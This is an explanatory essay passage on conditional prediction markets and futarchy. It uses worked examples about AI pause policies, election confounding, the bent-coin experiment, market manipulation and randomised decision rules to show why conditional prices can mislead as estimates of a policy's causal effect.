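The proof assumes that the bettor values every dollar equally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains that this assumption can fail when a bet is large enough that losing it would hurt, or too small to bother with.

Another proof works whatever the trader's attitude to risk. *Handout for HPS 122*, from a university course, shows that two ordinary bets can reproduce a conditional one. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if there is both a policy and a disaster costs 2 cents, and a contract that pays $1 if there is no policy costs 75 cents. A trader buys one of the first and 0.08 of the second, for 2 + 6 = 8 cents. If there is no policy, she gets 8 cents back, which matches the refund on a conditional contract bought at that price. If there is a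 policy, she gets $1 after a disaster and nothing otherwise. The conditional contract must therefore also cost 8 cents, which is 0.02 / 0.25. Otherwise, someone could profit without risk by buying the cheaper version and selling the other.

The payouts of the two ordinary contracts don't depend on why policies and disasters occur together. The contract on "policy and disaster" pays the same whether the policy caused the disaster, the disaster caused the policy, or something else caused both. The conditional price is calculated from the prices of these two contracts, so we can't use it to tell the three cases apart either.

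### A pause that looks harmful

Suppose the policy is a pause in training advanced AI systems, and the outcome is a large AI disaster that leaves people alive to settle the contract. Nobody knows yet whether AI is dangerous. These numbers are invented:

| | AI is dangerous (30% chance) | AI is not dangerous (70% chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a pause | 60% | 10% |
| Chance of disaster without a pause | 20% | 1% |
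| Chance of disaster with a pause | 10% | 0.5% |

The pause halves the risk in both columns. Its overall probability is

0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 25%.

Dangerous AI accounts for 18 of those 25 percentage points, so it is present in 72% of the worlds with a pause. It is present in only 12 of the other 75 points, or 16% of the worlds without one. The fair prices are therefore

P(disaster|pause) = 0.72 × 10% + 0.28 × 0.5% ≈ 7.3%

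P(disaster|no pause) = 0.16 × 20% + 0.84 × 1% ≈ 4.0%.

A legislator who compared these prices would conclude that a pause nearly doubles the risk. To find its real effect, imagine that someone imposes a pause, or forbids one, without regard to the danger. The chance that AI is dangerous then stays at 30% either way:

P(disaster|do(pause)) = 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 0.5% = 3.35%

P(disaster|do(no pause)) = 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 1% = 6.7%.

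The prices are misleading about the pause's effect because each covers a different set of worlds. The worlds that get a pause would have had a 14.7% risk without it, compared with 4.0% in the worlds that don't get one. That difference adds 10.6 points to the gap between the prices, and the benefit of the pause subtracts only 7.3, so the pause appears to raise risk by 3.3 points. With these chances of adoption, a pause would have to remove more than about 72% of the risk before the price with a pause fell below the price without one.

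Traders who knew every number in the example's table would set exactly these prices, so attracting more money to the market wouldn't help.

### An election and a nuclear attack

Early proposals for conditional markets tended to overlook this problem. In *Policy Markets*, a 1996 web page, Hanson suggested bets on war that the exchange would cancel unless Bill Clinton won re-election, and matching bets that it would cancel if he won. Hanson described the difference between the two prices as "directly relevant" to whether people should re-elect Clinton. The Iowa Electronic Markets priced each party's share of the 1996 vote conditional on whom the Republicans nominated, and Berg and Rietz (2003), in *Prediction Markets as Decision Support Systems*, similarly presented such prices as a way to support decisions.

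Hanson (1999) warned in *Decision Markets*, the slides for a talk, of "trouble" when the person making the decision knows more than the traders. In a later set of slides, *Conditional Markets*, he called this problem decision selection bias. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006) described it in statistical terms in *Five Open Questions About Prediction Markets*. Their last question was how to separate correlation from causation, and they pointed out that many proposed uses of these markets take the direction of causation for granted.

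The LessWrong post *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (Anders_H, 2015) gives a small example. Hillary Clinton is running for president against Jeb Bush, and voters want to avoid a nuclear attack by Kim Jong Un, who hates Clinton. A rebellion may remove Kim first. There are seven equally likely worlds, so every probability can be found by counting. In each world, whether an attack happens does not depend on who wins the election.

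| Kim's fate | Election winner | Number of worlds | Worlds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in power | Clinton | 2 | 1 |
| Stays in power | Bush | 2 | 1 |
| Overthrown | Clinton | 1 | 0 |
| Overthrown | Bush | 2 | 0 |

An attack happens in two of the seven worlds, and that would remain true if someone forced either candidate to win. But Clinton wins in three worlds and Bush in four, with one attack in each group, so the conditional prices are 33 cents for Clinton and 25 cents for Bush. Voters who relied on these prices to prevent an attack would elect Bush, even though electing him wouldn't make one less likely. He looks safer only because he wins more often in the worlds where Kim falls.

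Some readers found the example contrived, and one asked when people learn Kim's fate. If they learn it before trading, the gap disappears, because the chance of an attack is one half under either candidate if Kim survives and zero under either if he doesn't. Anders_H replied that the problem arises when people trade, then learn something relevant, then make the decision. The same is true of the pause example. If a public test had already shown that AI was dangerous, the prices would be 10% with a pause and 20% without one, which is the right comparison.

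Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias* states that conditional and causal estimates differ only when the decision uses information that the prices don't contain. "Information" here has to include anything that sways the decision and is related to the outcome, such as the temperament of a prime minister whom traders don't yet understand.

Dynomight's 2022 essay brought the argument to a wider audience by comparing conditional markets to observational studies. Traders who predict that two things will go together haven't shown that one causes the other, just as a researcher who finds a correlation hasn't. In a later post, dynomight acknowledged that Anders_H and others had made essentially the same point earlier. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson quotes that post and accepts that the prices can be badly biased, but thinks that using the markets to make the decision can avoid the problem in practice.

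A policy and a disaster can go together for several reasons, and these don't all bias the comparison in the same direction.

### Common causes

In the pause example, greater danger from AI makes both a pause and a disaster more likely. Any such common cause raises the price conditional on the policy relative to the price conditional on no policy, so the policy looks worse than it is.

The two traders in Manifold's conditional markets put extinction at 45% if someone shuts down an AI system for power-seeking, and at 13% if nobody does. This may be because a shutdown would show that AI systems do seek power. Few people would conclude from these prices that developers should leave such a system running.

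Other common causes make a policy look better than it is. Good relations between the United States and China would make an AI treaty more likely, and would also reduce the pressure on both countries to deploy unsafe systems. The chance of disaster could then be lower with a treaty even if the treaty did nothing. Slow technical progress could make a licensing law look better in the same way, by giving legislators time to pass it and researchers time to solve safety problems. Several of these causes could affect the same policy at once, so an outsider can't work out which way to correct the price just from knowing that traders are aware of common causes.

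### Disasters that trigger policies

Sometimes the outcome causes the policy. In dynomight's example of a carbon treaty, emissions rise, the climate changes in frightening ways, and voters demand a treaty. Emissions are then more likely to have risen in worlds with a treaty, even if the treaty has no effect on emissions.

This could matter enormously for AI policy. Suppose there is a 5% chance of an AI disaster by 2032. If one happens, there is an 80% chance that governments respond with a pause by the end of that year. If none happens, there is a 10% chance of a pause anyway. Assume also that the pause does nothing at all. The fair prices are

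P(disaster|pause) = 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.095) ≈ 30%

P(disaster|no pause) = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.855) ≈ 1.2%.

The useless pause appears to make a disaster about 25 times as likely. The direction of the error is predictable in this case, because disasters make strict policies more likely, which makes those policies look harmful. Disasters also make lax policies less likely, so a law that abolished safety rules would look safer than it was.

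A contract's wording can inadvertently allow the outcome to cause the policy. In a market on AI accidents by 2032 if the United States requires a training licence by 2028, an accident in 2027 could be the reason for the licence. Counting only accidents after 2028 would prevent the same accident from both causing the policy and settling the contract, but it would not remove factors that affect both the policy and the risk of later accidents.

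### What officials know

The people who decide on a policy may have information that traders lack, such as confidential test results. dynomight illustrates this with a proposal by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which traders would bet on whether he would reinstate a banned commenter if he read their appeal. Suppose an assistant screens the appeals and passes on only those with at least an 80% chance of success. Every appeal would then trade at 80% or more, however bad it looked, because the exchange would cancel bets on the appeals the assistant rejected.

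An AI regulator could have the same effect. Suppose it approves a new model only if its confidential tests put the chance of disaster below 1%. If traders trust the tests, a contract on disaster conditional on approval will trade below 1 cent for every model, including those that look most dangerous. These prices would be accurate, since a dangerous-looking model that passed would probably be safer than it looked. But abolishing the tests and releasing every model because of these prices would be a serious mistake.

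In that case, the officials' information makes release look safe. When officials choose between two risky options, the bias can go either way. Hanson's example in *Decision Selection Bias* is a company deciding whether to dismiss its chief executive. Traders know only the range of possible share prices under each choice, while the board knows the exact figures. On average, dismissing her would give a higher share price than keeping her. But each conditional price averages only over the cases in which the board makes that choice, and here those averages make keeping her look better.

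In a version for AI, suppose a pause is equally likely to work or to backfire by moving research to less careful developers abroad. Officials know which is true and always choose the safer option. The table gives the chance of disaster under two separate proposals, one to pause training and one to pause public releases.

| | If a pause would work | If it would backfire | Average | Conditional price |
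|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training pause | 8% | 3% | 5.5% | 8% |
| No training pause | 20% | 2% | 11% | 2% |
| Release pause | 2% | 12% | 7% | 2% |
| No release pause | 6% | 5% | 5.5% | 5% |

Imposing the training pause without the officials' information could halve the risk, yet the prices make the pause look four times as dangerous as doing nothing. The release pause, imposed with the same lack of information, would increase the risk even though the prices make it look safer. In both cases the officials' own choices lead to less risk than a fixed rule, so people who trust their officials might do best to ignore the prices and let the officials decide.

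Hanson says that he designed the chief executive example as a worst case, and that the problem is rare across the other patterns he tried. This is less reassuring for AI policy because a government considering a pause would care about its economic cost as well as the risk of disaster, whereas his board cares only about the share price, which is also what the traders are predicting. The government would therefore tend to pause only when the danger seemed high. That tendency is enough to reverse the prices in the worked example, even though the pause there reduces the risk whether or not AI is dangerous.

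### Policies that signal other policies

Adopting a policy can reveal what else a government is likely to do. In a market on Ukraine that dynomight discusses, a nuclear launch was 3.3 times as likely if NATO declared a no-fly zone. dynomight thinks this is probably because NATO and Russian planes would clash and the conflict would escalate. Another possible explanation is that a declaration would suggest that NATO's leaders were aggressive and might also send tanks, which could lead to a launch even if the no-fly zone made no difference.

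The measures that accompany an AI policy might well be protective. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the next government is cautious. A cautious government will require safety audits that cut the risk of disaster from 6% to 3%, and other governments won't require them. The chance of passing a law on reporting AI incidents is 75% under a cautious government and 25% under any other. Even if the reporting law has no effect, the fair prices are 4% with it and 5.5% without it, because the law is more likely to pass under a government that also requires audits.

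The accompanying measures could also be harmful. A government might pause commercial training because it planned to move the most advanced work into a secret military programme with weaker safeguards. An outsider who doesn't know which measures traders expect can't tell whether the price makes the policy look better or worse than it is.

Choosing dates carefully doesn't solve this either. dynomight imagines a bet on a company's share price in two years, conditional on its chief executive being fired within a month. The executive is terrible, but a new owner is rumoured to hate the executive and to be planning to ruin the company out of spite. A firing would suggest that the rumour was true, so the price conditional on a firing is low, which makes the executive look valuable.

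Accompanying measures should count as part of a policy's effect if the policy helped cause them, which is sometimes unclear. A legislator should credit the reporting law with part of the benefits of audits if passing it built public support for audits, but not if both came from the same cautious government, because then her vote on reporting would not affect audits.

### Reactions before a policy passes

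Companies may change their behaviour because they expect a policy, whether or not it passes. Suppose a legislature is considering a safety law, and AI companies try to avoid it by adopting voluntary safeguards. There is a 50% chance that they do this, which cuts the risk of disaster from 6% to 3%. The law then has only a 20% chance of passing, compared with 80% if they do nothing. If the law passes, it removes a third of whatever risk remains. The fair prices are

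P(disaster|law) = 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 4% = 3.6%

P(disaster|no law) = 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 6% = 3.6%.

The prices make the law look useless, even though it reduces the risk by a third wherever it passes. They also don't show that the threat of the law led some companies to become safer.

Expecting a pause can also increase the danger, because companies might rush to finish their largest training runs before it began. The rush would be worst in the worlds where a pause was most likely, which would raise the price conditional on a pause. A surprise pause would avoid this harm, so the price would overstate its danger. But a democratic government can rarely surprise anyone with a major law, so someone deciding whether to propose a pause should count the expected rush among its harms. By the time legislators vote, the rush may already have happened, in which case they should no longer count it.

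Other companies might start complying before a law passed and continue even if it narrowly failed. That would reduce the risk whether or not the law passed, and make the law's apparent effect smaller. All these reactions are plausible, so we can't tell the overall direction of the bias without knowing how companies would respond.

### Prediction and choice

A conditional price can still help someone predict what will happen. One commenter on Anders_H's post argued that the failure to give causal answers might not be a flaw in the market, because a market only combines people's information about which events will happen together.

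In the worked example, an insurer pricing disaster cover for a world where a pause passes would use 7.3%, because most pauses happen when AI is dangerous. If it used the causal figure of 3.35%, its premiums would cover less than half of its expected losses.

The same holds for anyone estimating the overall risk. Weighting the two conditional prices by the chance of a pause gives

0.25 × 7.3% + 0.75 × 4.0% ≈ 4.9%,

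which is the correct probability of a disaster. Using the causal figures instead would give 5.9%, because that calculation ignores the fact that pauses tend to happen where they are most needed. Someone who heard that a pause had passed should therefore raise her estimate from 4.9% to 7.3%. She could also be glad that it had passed, since the risk in such worlds would otherwise have been 14.7%.

It is harder to say what a legislator should do with the prices. Anders_H treats this as a dispute between two theories of rational choice. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best evidence of a good outcome, while causal decision theory recommends the one with the best effects. He argues that people who followed the evidential theory in the election example would wrongly vote for Bush. Hanson connects this to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which a person's choice can't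 change what a predictor has already put in a box but is evidence of it.

The dispute may matter less for a pause than it seems. A legislator who votes for a pause only because of a market price isn't responding to any private evidence of danger, so her vote gives her no new evidence about whether AI is dangerous. Under both theories, she should then compare 3.35% with 6.7%. She can't get those figures from the two prices alone, because the prices would also be 7.3% and 4.0% if governments chose pauses at random and a pause caused the risk to nearly double.

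## Does the bias disappear if the market makes the decision?

In the pause example, the conditional prices mislead because governments tend to pause when they have signs of danger that traders lack. Hanson's remedy is to have the government follow the prices instead of its own judgement. In *My Best Idea* (2026), he dates the idea to a web page he posted on 25 April 1996. He defines a decision market as a set of conditional markets, one for each option. In the form of government he calls futarchy, voters still choose the goals, but the government commits in advance to taking whichever option the prices favour.

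### What Hanson's remedy requires

The fair prices in that example are 7.3% with a pause and 4.0% without one, although a pause halves the risk. If the government promises to pause exactly when the contract on disaster is cheaper with a pause, and nobody will learn anything new before it acts, then a pause is no evidence about the danger. The decision follows from prices that traders can already see. The chance that AI is dangerous therefore stays at 30% either way, and the fair prices become 3.35% with a pause and 6.7% without one. These are the causal figures, so the government correctly pauses.

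*Decision Selection Bias* also suggests that officials who want to keep the decision could trade in the markets themselves. A regulator with secret test results would then buy and sell until the prices reflected those results.

The moment of decision also has to be clear. Hanson would measure prices over a short period announced in advance, and pay traders more for information just before that period begins, so that news comes out before the measurement rather than during it.

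### The bent coin

In 2025 dynomight replied that following the prices doesn't solve the problem, because each trader has to bid before she knows what the other traders know. The argument starts with a bent coin that is equally likely to have a 20% or a 60% chance of landing heads, so a contract that pays $1 on heads is worth 40 cents. The seller then says that a machine will scan the coin after the sale, and that the buyer will get her money back unless the coin favours heads. The contract is now worth 60 cents, because the bet stands only if the chance of heads is 60%.

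A market can do the work of the scanner. Let the bet go ahead only if the contract closes above 50 cents, and suppose the other traders are good but imperfect judges. They push the price above 50 cents 80% of the time if the coin's chance of heads is 60%, and 30% of the time if it is 20%. When the bet goes ahead, there is a 73% chance that the coin is the better one, so the contract is worth

0.73 × 60 + 0.27 × 20 ≈ 49 cents.

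The trader still thinks the coin has a 40% chance of landing heads, but she should pay up to 49 cents.

She can safely overpay only while she expects other people to stop a bad bet. If her own purchase would push the price past 50 cents, she would commit herself to a coin she expects to land heads 40% of the time. Prices should therefore be least reliable for options that look unlikely to be chosen, but the option with the highest price might still be the best one.

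dynomight's next example shows that it might not be. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin that has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. The exchange will flip whichever coin has the higher price and refund bets on the other. If traders discover that B always lands tails, its price will collapse and everyone who bought it will get a refund. If they discover that it always lands heads, the buyers will win. A contract on B is therefore worth more than one on A, even though A is more likely to land heads.

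### The experiment on Manifold

A Manifold user, Bolton Bailey, turned this example into a real market. Under the rules, everyone would learn the nature of coin B 24 hours before trading closed. According to *Experiments with Futarchy*, the price of B quickly rose to about 90%. Another user opened side markets on the two coins to try to correct the prices, but the gap remained.

The high price was reasonable. If there is a chance α that traders pick the wrong coin after the announcement, a contract on B is worth

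0.59(1 − α) / [0.59(1 − α) + 0.41α].

This equals $1 if they never make a mistake and 90 cents if they make one about 14% of the time. It falls to 59 cents only if they ignore the announcement and choose at random.

The experiment doesn't show that the market made a bad choice. By the close, traders knew which kind of coin B was and could choose it only if it always landed heads. That gives

0.59 + 0.41 × 0.60 ≈ 84%

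as the overall chance of heads, compared with 60% for someone who had to choose in advance. The early price of B was a poor guide to B, but it did no harm because nobody acted on it.

*Experiments with Futarchy* compares the set-up to gerrymandering, a real weakness of elections that careful design can limit. It objects that real decisions rarely come with exact odds, or with a scheduled announcement just before the market closes. But the bent-coin argument doesn't require exact odds, since it applies to any trader who thinks others may learn something. And although few governments schedule the release of new information about AI, test results and incidents are frequent enough that traders would expect some before a decision.

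The same article describes a contest that went better for futarchy. A user called Tumbles played rock-paper-scissors against Manifold. In each round he locked in his move, and traders then bet on whether Manifold would win the best-of-seven series if it played rock, paper or scissors. Manifold played the move with the highest price and won 4–3. This is very weak evidence, since a player choosing at random would win such a series half the time.

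### Price, information, decision

Hanson agrees that the price of B was badly biased. He attributes the bias to information that arrives after traders set the price but before someone decides. If the information arrived before the price or after the decision, the bias would disappear. He thinks a well-run futarchy can usually arrange this.

dynomight had anticipated part of this answer with a version in which nobody knows the order. Each day a random number from 1 to 30 determines what happens. On a 1, the exchange settles the markets immediately, and on a 2, it reveals the nature of coin B. The decision is therefore as likely to come before the revelation as after it. Suppose traders expect B to have the higher price if the decision comes first. The contract on B is then worth

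0.59 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.59) ≈ 74 cents,

which is indeed above the 60 cents for A. If the decision comes first, the exchange will flip the worse coin.

The mistake lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point here, but the loss could be larger. If B had only a 45% chance of always landing heads, its contract would still be worth 62 cents, and the exchange would choose it over a coin with a 60% chance of heads. So a government that follows the prices can still choose badly if traders think news might arrive before it decides.

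Hanson's solution is to hold a separate decision market just before each possible moment of decision, with "wait" as a third option. On any day, flipping A would then be worth 60 cents and flipping B 59 cents. Waiting for the revelation would be worth about 84 cents, so the market would recommend waiting.

For an AI pause, this might mean a monthly market on whether to pause now, rule out a pause for a year, or decide next month. The contract on waiting would be hard to price because its value would depend on how well the government chose in later months. If waiting usually won, the exchange would also refund nearly every bet on pausing now, so traders would have little reason to study what a pause would do. They would have to do that work in the month when it mattered, possibly during a crisis.

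### Why no payout rule works

dynomight offers a proof that no contract can make traders bid what they believe if the exchange cancels bets whenever the final price falls below some threshold. In the proof, a trader pays price x, the final price is y and the outcome is z. The payout can be any function of x, y and z, except that the trader gets x back if y is below the threshold.

Consider two traders, Mia and Leo, who are asked how likely a policy is to succeed. Both think there is a 50% chance that the government will adopt it, and both think that it will succeed 60% of the time if adopted. They also agree about which final prices and outcomes would go together in those cases. They disagree only about the cases in which the government rejects it:

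| | Success if the market favours the policy | Success if the government adopted it anyway | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | 60% | 50% | 55% |
| Leo | 60% | 10% | 35% |

Mia and Leo have the same beliefs about the cases where the policy goes ahead, and each gets a refund where it doesn't. Every payout rule therefore gives them the same expected profit at any given price, so they will make the same bid. Since one of them thinks the policy has a 55% chance of success and the other thinks it has a 35% chance, no payout rule can reveal both beliefs.

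The proof needs some chance of cancellation and a trader who thinks the final price will contain information about the policy. Under Hanson's conditions, there is no such trader at the moment of decision. If Mia already knew everything she could learn from the final price, she would expect the same rate of success whether or not the policy went ahead, and her bid would match her belief. The theorem and Hanson's claim are therefore compatible. The remaining disagreement is whether traders could ever know that much when the purpose of a market is to combine information that different people hold. The theorem also assumes that a low price always leads to cancellation, so it doesn't cover a government that sometimes adopts the less popular option at random.

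### Can traders create the bias themselves?

Some critics of futarchy think the bias would be normal even if officials had no secrets and no news arrived. They argue that traders could come to share a belief about what a decision signals, and that the belief would then sustain itself.

Take a market on whether to close a government office that tests AI systems. AI is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. With the office open, the risk of disaster is 10% if AI is dangerous and 2% if it is safe. Closing the office adds one percentage point in either case. Traders expect an 80% chance of closure if AI is safe and a 20% chance if it is dangerous, since closing the office would be a sign of confidence that AI is safe. The conditional prices then put the risk of disaster at 4.6% if the office closes and 8.4% if it stays open. A government that followed these prices would close the office, even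 though closing it raises the risk from 6% to 7%.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that closure and safety are correlated. If the government only follows the final prices, anyone who can see those prices already knows what it will do, so its decision reveals nothing more. If trading ends with everyone putting the danger at 50%, a contract on disaster should be worth 7 cents with closure and 6 cents without it.

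The mistaken belief could still survive because of the refunds. A trader who sees the contract for an open office selling at 8.4 cents knows that it is too expensive. If she sells it and the office closes anyway, the exchange cancels her trade and she earns nothing. She profits only if she can, alone or with others, push the price below 7 cents and change the decision. A wealthy trader could do that easily, so such errors seem unlikely to be the usual result in a busy market. In a market with two traders, like Manifold's on AI extinction, one person could cause the error or correct it.

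### Paying traders to tell the truth

Refunds also let people profit by misleading the government. Suppose a government will either license AI developers or audit them, depending on which policy has the higher price on a contract that pays $1 if there is no AI disaster by 2035. Licensing trades at 80 cents, which is correct. Audits trade at 50 cents, but one trader knows they are worth 70.

If she only buys audits up to 70 cents, the government chooses licensing and she gets a refund. If she also sells licensing down to 65 cents, the government chooses audits, so she keeps her expected profit on audits and the exchange cancels her losing trades in licensing. Her trades have raised the risk of disaster from 20% to 30%, though she cared about the policy only as a way to make money. Other traders could buy licensing back up to 80 cents, but only if they had time before the market closed.

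*Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* describes this kind of manipulation as costless after the event, and credits Othman and Sandholm (2010) with proving that experts can gain from it. The problem arises when the government always chooses the option with the best forecast. Chen, Kash and colleagues found that a decision maker can give experts strict incentives for honesty only by choosing at random and giving every option a nonzero chance.

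The chances needn't be equal. The government could choose the favourite 99% of the time and the other option 1% of the time, as long as the exchange adjusts the payouts. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, show that a winning contract should pay $1 divided by the chance its option had of being chosen. There are no refunds. An option with a 1% chance pays $100 per contract if the government picks it and it succeeds, so the expected payout is the same as if the government were certain to pick it:

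0.01 × $100 × P(success) = $1 × P(success).

This also removes the bias in the two-coin example. If traders learn that B always lands heads, B has a 99% chance of being flipped, and its contract pays about $1.01 if it is, which is worth $1 on average. If they learn that B always lands tails, the contract pays nothing, and the buyer loses her money instead of getting it back. B's contract is therefore worth 59 cents at the start, and A's is worth 60 cents.

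Researchers have used this method where random choices do no harm, such as in choosing which scientific studies to repeat. *Replication Markets* (Liu, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) describes a project to forecast whether social science findings would hold up if the studies were repeated. DARPA, the American military's research agency, funded the project. The agency's programme covered about 3,000 papers but could pay for only about 250 replications. In the simplest version, each study has a 5% chance of being selected, and winning bets on the selected studies pay twenty times as much.

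Some methods avoid random choices but lose some of what makes a market useful. Chen and colleagues show that a decision maker can often get an honest recommendation from a single expert, but this loses the benefit of combining many people's knowledge. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) proposes scoring forecasts against proxies instead of the outcome itself, which would let the government always choose the favourite. This proposal draws on methods that score people against one another's answers, and for AI risk it could have the same weakness as reciprocal scoring, which is that careful forecasters may all be wrong in the same way.

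### What randomising costs

In a simpler scheme, the government announces a 1% chance that it will ignore the market and choose by coin flip. Bets count only if that happens. Otherwise, the exchange refunds everyone and the government uses the prices however it likes. Since a coin flip has nothing to do with how dangerous AI is, the prices should match the causal probabilities.

The drawback is that nearly every bet is called off. A week of research that would earn a trader $10,000 in an ordinary market would earn her $100 on average here, so the stakes must be a hundred times larger to give her the same incentive.

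Defenders of the scheme point out that this needn't cost a hundred times as much. A sponsor who would have spent $10,000 to attract traders could pay an insurer slightly more than that to provide $1 million in the 1% of cases where the bets count. Alternatively, an exchange could run a hundred markets on unrelated decisions and pick one at random to count, so traders could use the same money in all of them. Both ideas seem sound for markets that settle in a few months. But for an outcome ten years away, the insurer and the traders in the chosen market would have to set aside very large sums until settlement.

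Rare settlement also makes manipulation cheaper unless honest traders' stakes grow too. With two options, each contract counts only 0.5% of the time. An AI company that wanted to prevent a pause could take a position that would lose $10 billion if the contract counted, at an average cost of $50 million. It would still have to prove it could cover the loss. The company could then set the price unless other traders had access to similar sums, in which case they would take the opposite side.

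Hanson prefers to randomise in one direction. He thinks it is cheaper to cancel some changes at random than to impose changes that nobody wanted, and suggests rejecting 5% of those that would otherwise pass. A reader of *Decision Selection Bias* asked whether the bets would have to depend on the rejection being random. The pause example suggests that they would. If the exchange treats random rejections like any other decision not to pause, they are such a small share of the total that the price without a pause rises only from 4.0% to 4.2%. With a separate contract for random rejections, the fair prices are:

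| | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Government wants a pause and imposes one | 7.3% |
| Government wants a pause, but the draw rejects it | 14.7% |

These prices cover the same kind of world, so the gap between them measures the effect of the pause, which halves the risk. It measures the effect only in cases where a government would want to pause, but those matter most to a government considering one. Scott Alexander announced his own fix in January 2026, which Hanson links to without comment.

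Randomised bets can also change which theory of rational choice a market follows. Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher in decision theory, argued in 2017 that ordinary futarchy follows evidential decision theory, because it picks the option associated with the best outcome. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor has put $1 million in a closed box only if it expects the player to leave behind a second box containing $1,000. Traders would price the million high if the player takes only the closed box and low if she takes both, so futarchy would choose the closed box alone. If bets count only when a coin flip that the predictor can't foresee makes the decision, the contents of the closed box don't depend on the flip, and the two prices must be the same. The market then favours taking both boxes, in line with causal decision theory. If the predictor can foresee the flip, the prices differ again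 and the market favours taking only the closed box.

### Could a government randomise or delegate an AI pause?

Randomising a pause would be dangerous if the threat from AI were real. In the example, each random rejection raises the risk of disaster by about 7.3 percentage points. A government that randomly rejected 5% of the pauses it wanted would get better market prices, but would add nearly 0.4 points to the average risk in the cases where it wanted a pause. Randomly rejecting 5% of decisions might be reasonable for a policy on school lunches, but 0.4 points is a large increase in risk when the disaster could kill millions of people.

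The government would also have to honour the result. Suppose it flips a coin but learns whether AI is dangerous before acting on the result. If the coin requires a pause and AI is safe, or forbids a pause and AI is dangerous, the government overrules the coin half the time, and the exchange refunds the bets whenever it does. The fair prices are 4.9% with a pause and 4.4% without one, so the pause looks harmful again, although it still halves the risk. Traders would set the same prices if they merely expected the government to behave this way.

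A government seems unlikely to keep such a promise. A minister would have to tell the public that AI systems looked dangerous, that a pause would help, and that training would continue because of a random draw. Governments do use lotteries to choose jurors and select tax returns for audit, but each of those choices affects one person and later draws correct any bad luck, whereas a decision about a national pause might come up only once.

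Delegating the decision to an ordinary decision market avoids the lottery but brings back the timing problem. Hanson's conditions require that nobody learns anything important between the price and the decision. A legislature takes months to pass a law, and AI developers could report a serious incident in the meantime. A standing law that let an agency impose a pause within a day of the market's close would come closer to meeting the conditions, but legislators could repeal it if they disliked the market's decision, and traders would take that into account.

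The people who know most about the danger also tend to have a stake in the decision. Employees of AI companies have seen unreleased systems, and many own shares that would lose value in a pause. Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023) show that honesty can't be guaranteed when the people reporting care about the decision. The decision maker can reduce manipulation by spending more on rewards or by giving the reports less influence. With billions of dollars at stake in a pause, the rewards would have to be enormous, and giving market prices less influence would mean returning the decision to officials.

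Suspicion of manipulation might undermine a market even when nobody is manipulating it. In experiments by Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), people acting as managers made too little use of market prices when manipulators were present, and they also chose worse policies when they wrongly suspected manipulation. A government that had agreed to follow a market on an AI pause would face the same doubts from voters and its own officials, and the companies that lost from the decision would have a strong incentive to encourage those doubts.

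Smaller decisions are more promising. A regulator could randomly choose which AI developers get a surprise inspection, or which of them must adopt a new security rule six months early, and traders could bet on the number of incidents at each. The bets would settle quickly, and there would be enough cases to make random selection routine. The prices would estimate how inspections affect incidents at one company, which is a much narrower question than how a pause would affect the risk of extinction.

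## Can a policy's effect be recovered without randomising the policy?

Economists and doctors often estimate the effect of something nobody can randomise, such as a war or a lifetime of smoking. We could try their methods on an AI policy, using market prices or forecasts as data. Each method relies on an assumption in place of randomisation, and some of these assumptions are hard to believe when the policy is a law on advanced AI.

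### Adjusting for the danger

The prices in the pause example mislead because AI is dangerous in 72% of the worlds with a pause and only 16% of the worlds without one. If markets priced disasters separately for dangerous and safe AI, we could correct this by giving dangerous AI its overall weight of 30% in both cases. Write C for the confounder, the factor that affects both whether the government adopts the policy and how things turn out. The adjustment formula is

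P(O|do(B)) = P(C)P(O|B and C) + P(not C)P(O|B and not C).

An ordinary conditional price averages the same two risks but weights them by P(C|B) and P(not C|B). In the example, the formula gives the correct causal figures of 3.35% with a pause and 6.7% without one.

Adjusting for the confounder C requires five prices, one for C and one for disaster under each of the four combinations of C and the policy. The exchange would refund all bets on disaster under a given combination unless that combination occurred. Someone must also be able to settle whether C is true, so "AI is dangerous" could not serve as C because nobody can rule on it.

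A published safety test could serve as a proxy for the danger. Suppose the test flags 80% of dangerous systems and 10% of safe ones, while officials respond to the danger itself, which they learn about from other sources. Adjusting for the test result gives a risk of 5.7% with a pause and 5.1% without one. That is closer to the truth than the raw prices of 7.3% and 4.0%, but the pause still looks harmful. If officials looked only at the published test, adjusting for it would remove all of the bias, even if the test were poor, because the test would be the only link between the danger and the pause. The most useful contracts are therefore about what officials will see. In practice, officials see a great deal, including private briefings, opinion polls and reports on foreign rivals.

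Adding variables can also make the estimate worse. A pause works by reducing the number of large training runs, so an analyst who compared only worlds with the same number of runs after the pause would miss its benefit. The variables need to describe the world as it is before the government decides whether to pause.

### Combinatorial markets

Ten yes-or-no confounders have 1,024 combinations, so adjusting for all of them would take 2,048 conditional prices on disaster, one with the policy and one without it for each combination. It is already hard to attract ten traders to each existing market on AI disasters.

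A combinatorial market can quote all these prices without a separate pool of traders for each one. A sponsor funds an automated trader, which keeps a probability for every combination of answers and offers odds on any bet about them. With three questions (whether the test flags the system, whether there is a pause and whether there is a disaster), there are eight combinations. Someone might think that disaster is more likely than the market implies if the test flags the system and there is no pause. If she bets on that, the automated trader moves probability from "flagged, no pause, no disaster" to "flagged, no pause, disaster" and leaves the other six probabilities unchanged.

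Under the usual pricing formula, the sponsor's maximum loss grows in proportion to the number of questions if every combination of answers starts out equally likely. Twenty yes-or-no questions have more than a million combinations, but the sponsor can lose at most twenty times the maximum for one question.

DARPA planned an exchange of this kind, the Policy Analysis Market. According to *Prediction Markets* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2004), it would have covered subjects such as Egypt's economic growth and American military withdrawals, and offered combinations of contracts. DARPA cancelled it in 2003 after an outcry over betting on terrorism.

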